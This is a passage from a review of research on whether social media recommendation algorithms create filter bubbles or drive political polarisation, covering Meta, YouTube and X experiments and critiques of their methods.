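| Like-minded | 53.7% | 48.1% | 36.2% |
| Cross-cutting | 20.7% | 18.7% | 27.9% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 33.2% | 35.9% |
| Like-minded share of partisan content | 72% | 72% | 56% |

On a typical day, someone with the usual feed saw 267 posts, 143 of them from like-minded sources. Someone whose feed demoted those sources saw 255 posts, 92 of them from like-minded sources. Political content made up 13.5% of participants' Facebook feeds. If it made up the same share of the like-minded posts lost through the demotion, people lost only about seven like-minded political posts a day.

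The demotion also reduced uncivil content from 3.15% to 2.81% of what people saw, and content from sources that Facebook had repeatedly caught posting misinformation from 0.76% to 0.55%. People partly resisted the change, though. They reacted to fewer like-minded posts in total, but were more likely than people with the usual feed to react to the ones they saw. They also saw more cross-cutting posts but reacted to a smaller share of them.

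Nyhan and colleagues registered eight attitude measures in advance, including affective polarisation, extremity of ideology, positions on issues and belief in false claims. None changed significantly. For seven of the eight, the estimated effect was no larger than 0.03 standard deviations in either direction, and the researchers could rule out effects beyond about 0.1. The eighth measured whether people's votes and views of the candidates fitted their ideology. The estimate was 0.056, with a range from 0.001 to 0.111, which wasn't significant after correcting for the number of tests. A positive number means people with less congenial feeds became slightly more consistent, the opposite of what the filter bubble hypothesis predicts.

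For affective polarisation, the smallest effect the experiment could detect among its participants was 0.019, or about eight months of average growth on Cunningham's figures. The estimate for Facebook users in general is less precise, probably because the researchers had to weight some participants much more heavily than others to make the sample representative. An effect of 0.1 would equal three to four years of growth. The experiment therefore rules out large effects within three months, but it could have missed an effect on the general population that would matter if it kept growing.

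The researchers also checked whether some groups reacted differently, such as people with extreme views, little political knowledge or especially one-sided feeds. None of the 272 subgroup estimates was statistically significant.

A third experiment from the same project shows that the surveys could detect some changes. Guess and colleagues removed all reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds for three months. This cut the amount of political news they saw by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 31%. Polarisation again didn't change significantly, but participants knew less about the news, apparently because reshared posts had shown them more reliable stories than unreliable ones.

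### Meta's emergency changes

Facebook changed its usual ranking during these three months. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures around the election to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud, which Guess and colleagues hadn't reported. The comparison group in the chronological-feed experiment therefore had a ranking that changed partway through and restricted unreliable news more than usual.

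Bagchi and colleagues used Facebook's dataset on shared links to estimate how much this mattered. From 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021, the share of news views that went to untrustworthy outlets was about 24% lower than in the rest of the year they examined. They concluded that the emergency measures might account for a considerable part of the gap that Guess and colleagues had found, which was 41% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. (This is the same gap as the 69% increase above, measured from the other side.)

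A rough calculation suggests that the emergency measures don't explain the whole gap. For every 100 untrustworthy posts in the chronological feed, the ranked feed had 59. If the measures reduced that number by 24% throughout the experiment, the ranked feed would have had about 78 without them (59/0.76), still 22% fewer than the chronological feed. The period Bagchi and colleagues identified covers only a little more than half of the experiment, which would leave a larger gap. But false claims about the election probably surged in November, so the measures may have suppressed more than 24% of untrustworthy posts. They would have had to suppress about 41% to explain the whole gap.

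The two teams also measured different things, so this arithmetic is inconclusive. Bagchi and colleagues counted views of links to news outlets with poor ratings for accuracy, while Guess and colleagues counted all posts from users with two or more reports for misinformation. The emergency measures may also have changed the chronological feed, since people can reshare only what they have seen.

Guess and colleagues replied in a letter to *Science*. Their article had already acknowledged that the results might have been different with another ranking system. Bagchi and colleagues think this caveat is not enough, because readers would assume that the comparison was with Facebook's normal feed. According to Courthouse News, Meta told the editor of *Science* that it had been forthcoming about the measures. Michael Wagner, whom the project had appointed as an independent observer, said that Facebook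 had announced changes to its algorithm publicly but that the researchers hadn't discussed them much. Wagner had earlier called the studies rigorous but complained that Meta set the agenda in ways that reduced the academics' independence.

The dispute mainly concerns the finding that ranking protects people from untrustworthy content, which can't be assumed to hold for Facebook in an ordinary month. It also weakens the result on attitudes in the chronological-feed experiment. If the normal ranking polarises people mainly through the kind of content that Meta suppressed in November, comparing the chronological feed with the emergency ranking would miss some of the effect.

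This criticism applies less to Nyhan and colleagues' experiment, because both groups had Facebook's ranking, with whatever emergency measures were in force. The gap between the groups in like-minded content also stayed fairly steady, apart from a technical fault on 2 and 3 November. But the measures may have removed some of the most inflammatory like-minded posts from both groups' feeds, leaving less for the demotion to remove. The estimates for attitudes also come only from surveys taken after the election, when participants had already been using Facebook under the measures for days or weeks.

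Later work has drawn similar objections. *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, objects that the comparison group "was not experiencing everyday Facebook" and that such research counts anything Facebook's fact-checking system missed as trustworthy. It cites an estimate that unflagged misleading posts about COVID vaccines had 46 times the total impact of those that fact-checkers caught.

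### A copy of YouTube

Researchers can avoid depending on a company by building the platform themselves. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, made a website that looked like YouTube, filled it with real YouTube videos and controlled what it recommended. They recruited 8,883 Americans for four experiments. The experiment in June 2021 was about gun control, and the two in April 2022 and one in May 2024 were about the minimum wage. In the first three, the team excluded people who took part twice or didn't use the site, which left 6,044 for the analysis.

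In these three experiments, people answered questions about the policy and came back a week later to watch videos. Liberals began with a liberal video and conservatives with a conservative one. Moderates got one or the other at random. After each video, people chose the next from four recommendations, until they had watched five. The balanced version of the site always offered two videos from each side. The slanted version offered three from the same side as the video they had just watched and one from the other. Afterwards, people answered the policy questions again.

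The slanted version was a mild filter bubble because it followed the latest video rather than the viewer's politics. A conservative who tried one liberal video would next see three liberal recommendations and one conservative one. For someone who chose at random, the chance p that a video was on the same side as the first video changed at each step according to

p′ = 0.75p + 0.25(1 − p)

Starting from 1, this gives 75%, 63%, 56% and 53% for the four choices, or 62% on average, compared with the 50% the balanced version would give. Over a session, the slant would add about half a congenial video.

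With slanted recommendations, liberal videos made up 6 percentage points more of liberals' choices than with balanced ones, and 12 points less of conservatives' choices. People's own preferences also affected what they watched. Under both versions, the share of congenial videos that liberals and conservatives chose was 4 to 5 points higher than random clicking would have produced.

In two cases, the slant also changed how long moderates stayed on the site. With slanted recommendations, those who began with a liberal video in one of the minimum-wage experiments stayed 7.3 minutes longer, and those who began with a conservative video in the gun-control experiment stayed 4.9 minutes less. These are large changes, as the average session lasted 23 minutes. Liu and colleagues suggest that their "moderates" were in fact somewhat liberal, and that a run of conservative videos annoyed them.

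In most comparisons, slanted recommendations had no significant effect on people's attitudes, which the researchers measured by averaging their answers into an index from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). The three experiments could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04 on this index. The recommendations also had no significant effect on affective polarisation or trust in the media.

There were two exceptions, both in the minimum-wage experiment whose participants came from the polling company YouGov. Slanted recommendations made conservatives more conservative by 0.03, and made moderates who had started with a conservative video more conservative by 0.05. An effect of 0.05 equals one person in five moving one step to the right on every five-point question. Liu and colleagues fairly call these effects small, but both remained statistically significant after correction for the number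 of tests, and both were in the direction the filter bubble hypothesis predicts. They didn't appear in the other minimum-wage experiment, which was run the same month with people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

The first video had a clearer influence. Among moderates who then received slanted recommendations, those who started with a conservative video ended up slightly more conservative on the policy than those who started with a liberal one. Balanced recommendations produced no such difference. The questions were therefore sensitive enough to detect persuasion, and slanted recommendations seem at least to have kept moderates on the side they were randomly assigned.

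In the May 2024 experiment, Liu and colleagues tested for a rabbit-hole effect by assigning 1,032 people a fixed sequence of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. The increase in extremity had no detectable effect, but moderates' opinions differed modestly depending on whether they had watched a liberal or a conservative sequence. However, this experiment had far fewer people in each comparison. For about 340 conservatives split between two sequences, the formula at the start of this section gives a minimum detectable effect of 0.3 standard deviations, though adjusting for people's earlier opinions would reduce it.

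Liu and colleagues had to create the increasing sequences artificially. In the real recommendations they collected from YouTube, extreme videos led on average to slightly more moderate ones. But those recommendations weren't personalised, so we can't infer from them what YouTube would show someone with a long partisan history.

Meta supported this research too. *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), the preprint covering the first three experiments, lists an unrestricted grant from the company among its funding sources. Meta doesn't own YouTube, but it has an obvious interest in whether recommenders polarise people.

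### No detectable effect and no effect

Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, argue that such experiments will usually underestimate social media's effects on a society. Nyhan and colleagues and Guess and colleagues mention several of the same problems as limitations of their studies. Bak-Coleman and colleagues think these problems are more serious, and that the method may have produced many of the results near zero.

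The most obvious problem is that the experiments were short. Suppose three months of a congenial feed raised affective polarisation by 0.01 standard deviations, too little for any of these experiments to detect. If every further three months added the same amount and nothing faded, the total after ten years would be 0.4 standard deviations, more than a third of the growth since the 1980s. But persuasion often fades. If each small effect wore off within weeks, people would be barely more polarised after ten years than after three months. The experiments don't show which is closer to the truth. Guess, who also worked on the YouTube experiments, told Pavlak (2025), in *Research Record*, that they rule out modest short-term effects on opinion, but that any long-term estimate would need further assumptions about how quickly persuasion decays.

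The participants were also adults who had been using these platforms for years, and many had firm opinions about Donald Trump and Joe Biden long before September 2020. A feed can hardly persuade people of what they already believe, and switching an algorithm off may not undo its earlier effects. For ethical reasons, Nyhan and colleagues reduced congenial content rather than increasing it, and they accept that an increase might have had a larger effect. They found no sign that the results depended on age or on how long people had been on Facebook. This somewhat weakens the objection, but the experiment included no teenagers and nobody who was seeing a ranked feed for the first time.

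An average can also hide a large effect on a few people. If a congenial feed made 1% of users more polarised by a full standard deviation and had no effect on anyone else, the average would rise by only 0.01 standard deviations. Facebook had 231 million monthly users in the United States in late 2020, so 1% would be more than two million people. Researchers can search for such a group only if they know what its members have in common. Nyhan and colleagues' 272 tests make it less likely that the group is made up of people with extreme views or very one-sided feeds, but its members might be lonely or have just lost a job. Such people may not have taken part, since only 1.3% of those who saw Facebook's invitation agreed to join the project.

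### Friends on the old feed

Suppose Maria gets a chronological feed for three months but her friends don't. They still see posts that Facebook's algorithm selects, and they reshare the angriest ones, which then appear in Maria's feed in order of time. The algorithm still partly influences what she sees. The same thing happens if Facebook demotes her like-minded sources, because the remaining posts come from people whose own feeds are unchanged. Statisticians call this interference between participants. Here it makes the difference between people whose feeds changed and people whose feeds didn't smaller than the effect of changing everyone's feed.

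People also influence one another outside the feed. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite an earlier Facebook experiment that showed some users how many people had said they had voted. The message produced about 60,000 extra votes directly and another 280,000 through those users' friends. Measuring only the people who received the message would have missed more than four fifths of its effect. Polarisation could spread in the same way. If a feed that matched her views made one person ruder to the other party, and her opponents were ruder in return, both sides would become more hostile, including people in the comparison group.

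Researchers can partly solve this by assigning whole clusters of friends to the same feed. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that social media companies already do this when they test their own products, but that the academics working with Meta assigned people individually. Assigning clusters would make small effects harder to detect, because an experiment with 23,000 people in 500 clusters behaves in some respects like one with far fewer participants.

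These arguments weaken the evidence against an effect without showing that there is one. Cunningham guesses that the total effect of social media is 10 or 20 times what such experiments would measure, after allowing for longer exposure, the influence of friends and Facebook having already reduced partisan content before the experiments. He concludes that the results are consistent with social media being responsible for the entire growth of polarisation in the United States. That seems too strong if the measured effect is below 0.03, since 20 times 0.03 is 0.6, a little over half of the growth. With Nyhan and colleagues' wider limit of 0.1 for the general population, even a multiplier of 11 would account for all of it.

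Cunningham nevertheless doubts, for reasons unrelated to the experiments, that social media caused most of the growth in affective polarisation in the United States. Polarisation had been rising for 20 years before social media existed, and much of the increase since 2014 has been among people without internet access. Cable television and talk radio still spread much partisan argument. Other countries with social media haven't seen a similar rise.

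## Experiments on X

Meta's chronological-feed experiment tested only what happens when people stop using a ranked feed. On X, Gauthier and colleagues also tested what happens when people start using one. They could do this because in 2023 about a quarter of their participants were already using the chronological "Following" feed instead of the default ranked "For You" feed.

### Seven weeks on an assigned feed

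The polling company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. In July 2023, the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 6,043 people who completed the first survey, 4,965 also completed the last. About 85% of them said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. A Swiss public research fund paid for the work, and X had no part in it.

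The study amounts to two experiments. Of the 1,206 people who started with the chronological feed, 580 switched to the ranked one. Of the 3,759 who started with the ranked feed, 1,841 switched to the chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues compared each group of switchers with people who started with the same feed and kept it.

| Result after seven weeks | Stayed chronological | Switched to ranked | Stayed ranked | Switched to chronological |
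|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritised issues important to Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called the investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Expressed anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching to the ranked feed made people's opinions more conservative. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), which would move someone from the middle of the sample to about the 55th percentile. In *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (Dolan, 2026), Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, said that such effects are small by the usual conventions but appeared after only seven weeks.

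The true effect could well be smaller. By the formula in the previous section, a simple comparison of 1,206 people can reliably detect only effects of about 0.16 or more. Adjusting for people's characteristics makes smaller effects detectable, but when an experiment is barely large enough to find an effect, statistically significant estimates tend to be too large.

Switching to the chronological feed had no significant effect on any of these opinions. The estimate for the whole index was 0.02 in the conservative direction, precise enough to rule out a liberal shift of more than about 0.03. Neither switch changed the combined measure of partisanship and affective polarisation. The University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) suggests that opinions on current issues may change faster than deeper political identities.

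People who had just switched to the ranked feed gave much the same answers as people who had been using it all along. This would make sense if the effect built up within weeks and then levelled off. But the long-term users had not been randomly assigned their original feed, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

### More activists and less news

To find out what the ranking changed, Gauthier and colleagues offered participants a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. 784 people ran it at the start and 599 at the end. A language model labelled the politics of each post and the type of account that published it.

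| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

Posts in the ranked feed had 13,212 likes on average, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. The ranked feed also contained fewer than half as many posts from news outlets.

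Gauthier and colleagues think the effect went only one way because of people's choices about whom to follow. Suppose a man switches to the ranked feed, sees posts by a conservative activist he has never heard of, likes them, and follows the account. If he later returns to the chronological feed, he will still see the activist's posts, because that feed shows everyone he follows.

Some of the data support this explanation. Among people who began with the chronological feed and let the researchers see whom they followed, those who switched to the ranked feed were more likely to follow conservative activists, but no more likely to follow liberal accounts. At the end of the experiment, their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had not switched. The two groups' chronological feeds had not differed in this way before the experiment.

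But only about four more people in every hundred followed any conservative account after switching, so the posts that X inserted from accounts they didn't follow probably helped persuade them. Among people who had used the ranked feed for years, 9.8% followed a conservative account, hardly more than the 8.0% of people who had stayed on the chronological feed. The explanation implies that the long-term users of the ranked feed should have followed many such accounts.

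The researchers also did not turn the algorithm on and then off for the same people. Dolan writes that turning it off "did not reverse this effect", but the people who turned it off were not those whose opinions had shifted during the experiment. A direct test would give chronological users the ranked feed for seven weeks, return them to the chronological feed, and survey them again some months later.

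### People who choose a chronological feed

Anyone using the chronological feed in 2023 had chosen it. These people were on average a year and a half older than users of the default feed, more likely to have a college education (63% against 56%) and more likely to use X for serious news (73% against 68%). If they are also easier for X's algorithm to influence, this alone could explain why switching it on had an effect and switching it off did not, without any lasting change in whom people followed.

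Gauthier and colleagues checked this in two ways. They reweighted the participants so that the two starting groups matched in age, education and similar characteristics, and the results held. They also used these characteristics to predict which feed each person would have started with. People's responses differed according to the feed they had actually been using, but not according to the predicted feed.

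These checks can't cover traits that the survey didn't measure. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), a collection of expert reactions, Belén Laspra of the University of Oviedo points out that personality or stronger political leanings could influence both which feed users choose and how they respond to a new one. Gauthier and colleagues accept this and give a desire for control as an example of such a trait.

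Chronological users were randomly chosen to switch to the ranked feed, so this objection doesn't affect the finding that the feed shifted the opinions of those who switched, but it does affect how widely the finding applies among the 54 to 55 million American adults who Laspra estimates use X. Most participants had never left the default feed, and the experiment couldn't measure how their first weeks with it had affected them.

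People who had to change feeds were slightly more likely to drop out than people who didn't (22.7% against 20.9%). The researchers recalculated the effects under unfavourable assumptions about who had left, and concluded that dropouts didn't explain the results.

### Conservative posts for both parties

If X's ranking created filter bubbles, it should make Democrats' feeds more liberal and Republicans' feeds more conservative. Gauthier and colleagues found that it made both more conservative. The table shows the conservative share of political posts:

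| Participants | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 5.4% | 9.3% |
| Republicans and independents | 52.4% | 54.2% |

The ranking showed Democrats more conservative posts, although the political posts they saw remained overwhelmingly non-conservative. It probably showed Republicans more conservative posts too, but the increase was small and the figure also includes independents. A general tilt to the right would produce this pattern even if X ignored each user's politics.

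In both groups, X's algorithm did promote activists from the user's own side more strongly than those from the other. Maria, for example, might see more conservative posts than in her chronological feed, but also many more posts from liberal activists. The evidence on whether the algorithm favours congenial content is therefore mixed, because the answer depends on whether researchers count all political posts or only those by activists.

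The experiment provides better support for the claim that exposure changes opinions, but the change doesn't look like the effect of a filter bubble. Republicans and independents accounted for nearly all of the shift. If separate bubbles had been pushing the parties apart, Democrats should have become more liberal too. However, the sample was too small to establish the difference between the parties with confidence, and hardly any Democrats with either feed called the investigations into Trump unacceptable, which left little room for a liberal shift on that question.

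The data don't show why X favoured conservative posts. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, told Science Media Centre Spain that the tilt may be a by-product of ranking posts by engagement. The algorithm would then favour whichever political posts were getting the most reactions, and could lean left in another country. Gauthier and colleagues also mention the preferences of the platform's owner as a possible cause. They ran their experiment after Elon Musk bought the company but about a year before he endorsed Trump, and earlier research had found a similar tilt before he owned it.

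### Moving hostile posts up or down

Switching to another feed changes many things at once, including the amount of news, entertainment and activism. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) changed mainly one kind of content, and did so without X's cooperation. Tucker and Allen (2025), in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media*, consider this independence the main advance, since platforms rarely agree to such experiments.

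In the first version of the article, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), the team describes the method. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their "For You" feed and sent it to a server, where a language model picked out the political posts. The model then checked each one for eight attitudes:

- hostility towards the other party
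- support for undemocratic practices
- support for political violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of other people
- a wish to keep one's distance from them
- a biased reading of politically charged facts

A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of these attitudes. Insulting Republicans wouldn't be enough by itself, but a post would qualify if it also told Democrats not to befriend them, attacked any senator who worked with them and called for violence.

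The experiment ran in July and August 2024, during the presidential campaign, and 1,256 people completed it. All were Democrats or Republicans whose feeds contained at least 5% political posts. For the first three days, the extension only recorded their feeds. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down the feeds of one group and added hostile posts that suited the participant's own politics to the feeds of another. Each group had its own control group with unchanged feeds.

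Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

| Change to the feed | Hostile posts seen | Warmth towards the other party | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts moved down | 91% fewer | +2.11 | 0.15 to 4.06 |
| Hostile posts added | 23% more | −2.48 | −4.79 to −0.17 |

Piccardi and colleagues calculate that each effect equals at least three years of the long-term trend in the United States. The intervals are wide, and either effect alone could be close to zero. But chance is an unlikely explanation, because the two effects were in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted, and short surveys inside the feed gave similar results. The effects didn't differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. About three quarters of participants said the extension hadn't affected their experience of X, so few of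 them are likely to have guessed what answers the researchers expected.

The changes also affected people's moods while they were scrolling. Participants rated their anger about five points lower on a 100-point scale when they saw fewer hostile posts, and about five points higher when they saw more. In a survey the day after the experiment, the groups no longer differed in their emotions but still differed in warmth towards the other party. Nobody knows how long the difference in warmth lasted after that.

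### Why this change affected polarisation

Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on affective polarisation after seven weeks, and the Meta experiments found none after three months. Piccardi and colleagues argue that changing the order of a whole feed, or the balance between the parties, is too diffuse a test. A chronological feed still contains many hostile posts, as the Twitter feeds from February 2023 showed, so switching to one would remove only a small part of the hostility. Piccardi and colleagues, by contrast, removed about nine tenths of the posts they targeted.

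Daniel Gayo Avello, a computer scientist at the University of Oviedo, says in Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation* that the result appears to contradict Meta's chronological-feed experiment. The two results need not conflict, because Meta's experiment did not test removing hostile posts. In the same article, Quattrociocchi interprets them as compatible because changing how much animosity people see has a measurable effect, even though changing how much they see of each side often does little.

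Piccardi and colleagues' experiment is only indirect evidence about filter bubbles. The posts they added made feeds both more hostile and closer to users' own views, so the experiment can't show which change made people colder towards the other party. Moving hostile posts down made people warmer, which suggests that hostility matters, but the team moved down hostile posts from both sides. A feed of friendly posts from the user's own party might not make people colder.

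### Six months on three platforms

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested whether such changes work over a longer period. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension changed the feeds of people who used X, Facebook or Reddit on a computer. The 9,386 participants got either their usual feeds or one of five alternatives:

- The first promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
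- Another did the same but also demoted insults and outrage.
- A third replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes about the parties.
- A fourth replaced them with political posts that a language model expected both parties to value.
- The last added news from 95 reliable sources across the political spectrum.

Across all five alternatives, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees, which Stray and colleagues equate to about two and a half years of the long-term trend. Only two had a significant effect on their own. Adding news reduced polarisation by 0.044 standard deviations, and promoting constructive posts while demoting hostile ones reduced it by 0.042. The experiment was too small to show whether these two worked better than the other three.

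The effect after several months was no larger than the one Piccardi and colleagues found after a week, so there is no sign that it kept growing. The comparison is loose because the feeds differed and Piccardi and colleagues measured only warmth towards the other party. Participants also used the three platforms together, so it is impossible to say how much of the change came from X.

With the alternative feeds, time on X rose by about 20 seconds a day, while time on Facebook and Reddit fell by similarly small amounts. But people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, especially with the feeds that added news or challenged stereotypes.

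*It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's post about its results, gives reasons to expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a feed for everyone. The extension couldn't change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. Less polarised users might also share less polarising posts with their friends, and politicians and journalists might write differently if constructive posts reached more people. No large platform has yet adopted such a feed for everyone.

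## Why the studies disagree

Suppose 70% of the political posts in Maria's feed are liberal, compared with 65% in a chronological feed from the accounts she follows and 80% if she picked every post herself. A researcher who compares her feed with an even mix (50% liberal) will find a large slant of 20 percentage points. A second, who compares it with the chronological feed, will find a slight slant of 5 points. A third, who compares it with Maria's own choices, will find that the recommender made her reading 10 points less one-sided. They would publish conflicting conclusions about the same feed without any of them making a mistake, because each used a different baseline.

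### What each design compares

Comparing a feed with an even mix of political posts shows how one-sided the feed is, but not why. The comparison also works best in a country with two parties. In the Netherlands, which has more than ten, a voter's feed would be very slanted if half of its political posts came from her own party.

Comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one measures what ranking adds to the user's choice of accounts, but the platform may have suggested some of those accounts. If Maria's chronological feed would have been only 55% liberal without such suggestions, the recommender's total contribution is 15 points rather than 5. Accounting for suggestions could also lower the estimate, since following Twitter's suggestions in 2022 led to more mixed networks than following accounts found through retweets. Earlier recommendations may have influenced the user's own choices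 too.

Some results have no benchmark. Zuiderveen Borgesius, Trilling and colleagues (2016), in *Should we worry about filter bubbles?*, cited evidence that 11% of Google searches differed because of personalisation, and concluded that nobody could tell whether this was a lot. A benchmark can also change during a study. Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that this happened in 2020, when Facebook took emergency measures.

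| Design | Component claim tested | Benchmark | Typical finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation models | Less variety; slant grows | The same simulated users with another recommender or none | Narrowing is possible, but its size depends on the assumptions |
| Platform logs | Favours congenial content | What friends and followed pages shared | Ranking removes a little cross-cutting news |
| Browsing panels | Slant grows | Earlier viewing, and other routes to the same content | Little drift towards extreme videos |
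| Sock-puppet audits | Favours congenial content; slant grows | Accounts with other histories, or an even mix | A clear slant, but little steady growth |
| Counterfactual bots | Less variety | What the real user watched next | Recommendations are less partisan than the user's choices |
| Captured feeds | Favours congenial content | A chronological feed | Angrier posts, and on average more from the other side |
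| Randomised experiments | Exposure changes opinions | People whose feeds did not change | Mostly no detectable change, with small shifts in some experiments on X |

News reports that seem to contradict each other may both have some support, since they can rely on different evidence. In August 2026, Engadget reported that X's algorithm prioritises ragebait, based on captured X feeds. *Examining media coverage of misinformation*, a page from the University of Pennsylvania's Media Bias Detector, argues that journalists blame algorithms for what users choose. It relies mainly on research about what people watch on YouTube.

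### How much an audit's set-up matters

Studies with the same design can also disagree. Using sock puppets, Haroon and colleagues found evidence that YouTube leaned right, while Ibrahim and colleagues found evidence that it leaned left. Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2024), in *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube’s Recommendation Systems*, tested how far such results depend on the auditor's choices.

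The researchers trained each sock puppet on 32 videos about subjects such as the flat earth. Some sock puppets watched obscure fringe videos, with 25,000 views on average, and others watched popular videos on the same subjects, with 5.9 million. Each then watched a popular or obscure starting video on a different subject and followed YouTube's recommendations for ten steps. Some always took the first recommendation, some always took the last, and others took ones in between.

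The researchers changed one choice at a time and ran the sock puppets they were comparing within seconds of each other. To allow for chance, they measured how much sock puppets with identical set-ups differed, and subtracted this from the difference between sock puppets with different set-ups. The table shows the differences that remained after this subtraction.

| Choice | Extra difference in average views | Other significant differences |
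|---|---|---|
| Looking at the first step or the tenth | 5.9 million | Variety of channels, topics |
| Keeping or clearing the viewing history | 2.7 million | Topics |
| Popular or obscure starting video | 1.5 to 2.9 million | Topics; variety of channels in one of two tests |
| Popular or obscure training videos | 0.8 to 1.8 million | Topics in one of two tests |
| Taking the first or the last recommendation | Not significant | Topics |
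| Logging in or using only cookies | Not significant | None |
| Clicking on a video or loading its address | Not significant | None |
| Watching from 10% to 100% of each video | Not significant | None |

The number of recommendations followed in a row mattered most. At the first step, the recommendations were about as varied as if they had been split evenly among 24 channels, and at the tenth, as if they had been split among nine. An auditor who stopped after one step would see much more variety than one who continued. This is a kind of narrowing, but only for a viewer who accepts every recommendation.

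The starting video affected the results more than the 32 training videos did. Brown and colleagues likewise found that the influence of earlier viewing faded after about two videos. An auditor who trains a sock puppet on conservative videos and then starts it on a liberal one may conclude that YouTube hardly personalises, while an auditor who looks at the homepage finds a strong slant.

Chandio and colleagues suggest that the two audits of YouTube's political lean may have conflicted because they used different kinds of account, viewing times and starting videos. Their own results support only the starting videos as an explanation, since neither logging in nor viewing time made a significant difference. But they ran only four sets of sock puppets for most configurations, so they could have missed sizeable effects. When they compared watching half of each video with watching a quarter, the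 confidence interval for the difference extended to 1.5 million views, as large as one of the effects of the starting video.

Chandio and colleagues measured popularity, channels and topics but not political slant, so their results can't show which methodological choice would make YouTube look left-wing or right-wing. They also didn't test the effect of the two audits' different ways of scoring slant, which could matter more than any difference they did test.

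### What the literature reviews found

Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues found little evidence in 2016 to justify worries about filter bubbles. Few news sites personalised their pages, most Europeans still got their news from traditional sources such as public television, and readers of partisan outlets also read mainstream ones. The researchers also doubted that personalisation technology was good enough to create filter bubbles, because people clicked on only 0.1% to 0.5% of targeted advertisements, though they accepted that the low rate might instead reflect distrust of advertising.

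This verdict depended partly on a lack of research, as the review found no comprehensive study of how algorithmic personalisation affected democracy. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues warned that problems could arise if the technology improved and personalised news became people's main source. Social media have since overtaken television as a source of news for American adults, so the reassuring part of the 2016 conclusion can't be assumed to hold today.

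In *Filter bubble*, Bruns (2019) called public concern about filter bubbles a moral panic, citing three studies from 2018 in which people with different interests or politics got largely similar search results. In a survey before the 2016 US election, only 23% of Facebook users and 17% of Twitter users said that most people in their networks shared their political beliefs. Readers of white supremacist sites were more likely than ordinary news readers to visit the *New York Times*.

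Bruns blames incompatible definitions for much of the conflict between studies, but his own definition adds to it. He says a filter bubble emerges when a group of people choose to communicate with each other "to the exclusion of outsiders". This definition leaves out the algorithm and requires near isolation. Maria's feed could be 95% liberal and still not count as a filter bubble if she also talked to Republicans. The evidence Bruns cites is therefore strong against the existence of sealed bubbles, but much weaker against the claim that recommenders add a moderate slant.

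Bruns also asked how Facebook's algorithm could identify a user's political allies if most people have such mixed networks. Later audits suggest that video platforms, at least, can use viewing history instead of friend networks, since YouTube gave partisan homepages to sock puppets that had only a viewing history.

The largest of these reviews, *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2024), examined 129 studies of echo chambers and filter bubbles. Of these, 76 supported the echo chamber hypothesis, 26 contradicted it and 27 had mixed results. Studies that used digital records of people's behavior to measure homophily (here, people's tendency to connect with others like themselves) tended to support the hypothesis. Studies of the content people were exposed to, and surveys about their overall media use, tended to contradict it.

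Researchers could reach different conclusions about Maria depending on what they measure. Suppose 95% of her reposts are from other Democrats, 70% of her feed is liberal, and she watches a television news programme that interviews politicians from both parties. A researcher who maps reposts would place her in an echo chamber, but one who surveys her about all her news sources probably would not.

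The count of 76 to 26 does not show whether recommenders cause echo chambers, since echo chambers can form without them. Albert and colleagues recommend sorting studies by what they measured before combining their results.

Differences in definitions and methods don't explain every conflict, because the studies also covered different platforms and periods. Facebook in 2020 and X in 2023 ranked posts differently, which may be why people's opinions shifted on one and not the other. TikTok's recommendations seem to have leaned towards Republicans in 2024 and towards the left in January 2026.

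### Feedback loops instead of bubbles

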